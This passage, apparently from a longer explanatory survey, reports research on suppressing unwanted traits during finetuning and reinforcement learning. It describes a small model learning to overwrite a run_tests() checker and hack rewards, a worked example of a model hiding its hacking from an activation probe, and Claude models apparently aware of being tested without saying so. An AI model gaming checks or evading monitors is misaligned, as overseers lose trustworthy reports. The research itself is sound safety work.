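Like steering during training, the trait adapter temporarily supplies the unwanted trait, so the task adapter has less of it to learn. In one experiment, the researchers translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the trait adapter on ordinary chats that a language model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned, so it didn't need examples about sports.

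Riché and colleagues compared three versions of the method with other approaches in nine such setups. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering did. Versions with gates that vary the adapters' strength from token to token kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. None of the other approaches gave a better average trade-off, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the advantage may be small. A random adapter of the same size worked no better than ordinary finetuning, so the benefit came from the trait the adapter had learned.

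The adapters had a clearer advantage when a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait. In one dataset, all the French text was encoded in a cipher that the model did not know, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, but inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher.

Inoculation prompting also left triggers, such as the system prompt "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", that could bring back the misalignment training seemed to have prevented. In three setups where this happened, the basic adapter created no new triggers of this kind, but the gated versions created some weaker ones. An automated search for other triggers found none for the basic adapter or the simpler gated version. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that none exist.

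These adapters learn the unwanted trait from example texts, so developers don't have to find a direction for it in the model's activations. They still have to know what the trait is and collect examples of it.

### Removing a proxy during training

In almost all of these tests, the unwanted trait was visible in the outputs. A proxy that agrees with the intended goal on every training input is a harder case, and steering towards it may not help. The model described earlier gives the right answer with probability σ(a·i + b·q), where the intended feature i and the proxy q both equal 1 throughout training. Steering towards the proxy adds a constant inside σ. This shrinks the gradients on a and b by the same factor, so it slows the learning of both without favouring the intended feature.

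Concept ablation, one of the methods that Riché and colleagues used for comparison, removes an unwanted direction from the activations during training. In the small model, this amounts to setting q to 0, so b gets no gradient and a has to do all the work. The table starts from a = 1 and b = 2 and trains each version until it is 99.9% sure of the right answer:

| Training | Final (a, b) | P(right) when i = 1, q = −1 |
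|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (3, 4) | 27% |
| Steered towards the proxy by 4 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| Proxy removed during training | (7, 2) | 99% |

Steering makes the model 99.9% confident from the start of finetuning, so it has almost nothing to learn. Without steering, the finetuned model relies on the proxy as much as it did before finetuning.

Concept ablation did worse on average than the inoculation adapters in the nine setups, but those setups did not test this situation. The small model also assumes that developers know exactly which direction encodes the proxy, and that this direction encodes none of the intended feature. A real network might represent the proxy in several places, and training could then use whatever the ablation missed.

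### Penalising hacks in a coding task

Reinforcement learning can produce unwanted behaviour that was almost absent at the start. *Steering RL Training* compares ways to prevent this in a task with a deliberate loophole. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check its code. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real checker. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it reward hacked on 79% of test problems.

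When a detector flagged an answer as a hack, the researchers either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for correct code or left the answer out of the training update. With a perfect detector, the penalty kept hacking at about 0%, while leaving hacks out resulted in 0.9%. The remaining hacking probably came from correct answers that also replaced the checker. The detector did not count these answers as hacks, so they still earned the reward, and the model kept learning to replace the checker.

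A perfect detector is seldom available in practice, so the researchers also trained a linear probe to recognise hacks from the original model's activations. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it led to 0% hacking. When the researchers instead used a perfect detector and deliberately flipped 10% of its outputs, hacking averaged 15% because the model learned the loophole in one of the three runs.

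A 90% accurate detector can still fail to discourage hacking. Suppose correct code earns 1 point and code that the detector flags loses 1 point. A hack earns the point and gets the penalty 90% of the time, so it averages 0.1 points. An honest but wrong answer earns nothing and gets the penalty by mistake 10% of the time, so it averages −0.1. The model therefore still scores higher by hacking on problems that it can't solve.

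The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking as well as hacking itself, but they did not test this. Chance may also partly explain the result, since each setting had only three runs, and most runs either avoided hacking or learned it thoroughly. A language model used as a detector was right only about half the time, which should make hacking even more rewarding relative to honest failure. Penalties based on its output still gave some protection.

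Less accurate detectors also made the model worse at programming, because they penalised or discarded honest answers. Inoculation prompting gave inconsistent protection, and in some runs the model still learned to hack almost all the time.

These results show that a signal from activations can be useful when developers have no perfect check on outputs. But the full set of tests identifies every hack in this task, so the results don't show that a probe can identify wrong reasons behind right outputs.

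### Whether training spoils the detector

The main objection to using a probe in training is that the model may learn to fool it. Suppose a model's tendency to hack depends on the sum of two entries in an activation, while the probe reads only the first:

| | Activation | Tendency to hack | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden from the probe | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

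A penalty based on the probe is the same for the last two rows, so training could produce either. If it produces the hidden version, the model still hacks, and the developers can no longer use the probe to detect it.

Something like this may have happened in the coding task. The detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training in runs where the model learned to hack, but fell only slightly or rose in the other runs. One model began to write much longer answers, which the language-model detector judged less accurately. *Steering RL Training* lists no hacked runs with the probe penalty in its main results, but later describes one in which superfluous comments and misleading explanations became more common in the code. There were too few such runs to tell whether fooling the detectors caused the hacking.

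Goodfire agrees that simple versions of probe training fail in this way, but says modest changes can prevent it. One is to have a frozen copy of the original model process the answers of the model being trained, and run the probe on the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so the model can't evade detection by rearranging its own activations.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested this on hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up. They trained probes for Google's Gemma 3 12B using verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Further probes on the frozen copy scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning used these scores as part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps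 cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from a more truthful model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer led to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
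| Withdrawals and corrections dealt with false claims | 13 |

The 58% figure also relies on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without any training, Gemma hallucinated roughly 30% less when the researchers used the same monitoring and inserted its corrections.

The model did not game the probes in any obvious way. It made about as many factual claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6. The reward probes also identified good corrections equally well from the frozen copy's activations and the trained model's own, so training had not degraded them. Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps and say that further optimisation could change this. Goodfire says the method has continued to work over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

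Using a frozen copy of the model protects the probe, but the copy's activations depend only on the text it reads. Two models that write the same answers with the same probabilities therefore get the same average reward, even if their internal computations differ. By the definitions used here, this is behaviour-level steering, although the reward model is built from activations. A probe on the activations of the model being trained could in principle distinguish such models, but the model could then learn to evade it.

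Methods that select parts of the gradient don't reward or penalise a probe's reading, so the objection applies to them less directly. Critics reply that these methods would be safe only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part. Nobody can do this yet, so the unwanted lesson could end up in the parts nobody understands. The meaning of a model's components can also drift during training, which would make their labels out of date, and Goodfire itself lists this as an open problem.

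Others are more hopeful that rewards based on internal states can work. People seem to feel compassion because of what they believe about a friend's feelings, even when the friend is far away, and this usually doesn't fade with age. The analogy suggests that such a reward can be robust, but it is no guide to building one into a language model.

Developers could also keep some tools out of training and use them only for testing. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and saving those that need more, such as language models that answer questions about activations, for a thorough check before release. This would help if the tools miss different problems. But the company notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might also evade others.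 It describes all such solutions as hypothetical and presents no experiment on this one. According to the host's summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two of Goodfire's leaders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, acknowledged that their techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models today.

Developers increasingly need detectors that read activations. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading what the model writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. In safety tests, its output suggested that two Claude models believed they were in a test more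 often than they said so. Anthropic now builds some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Training against them could make them even less reliable.
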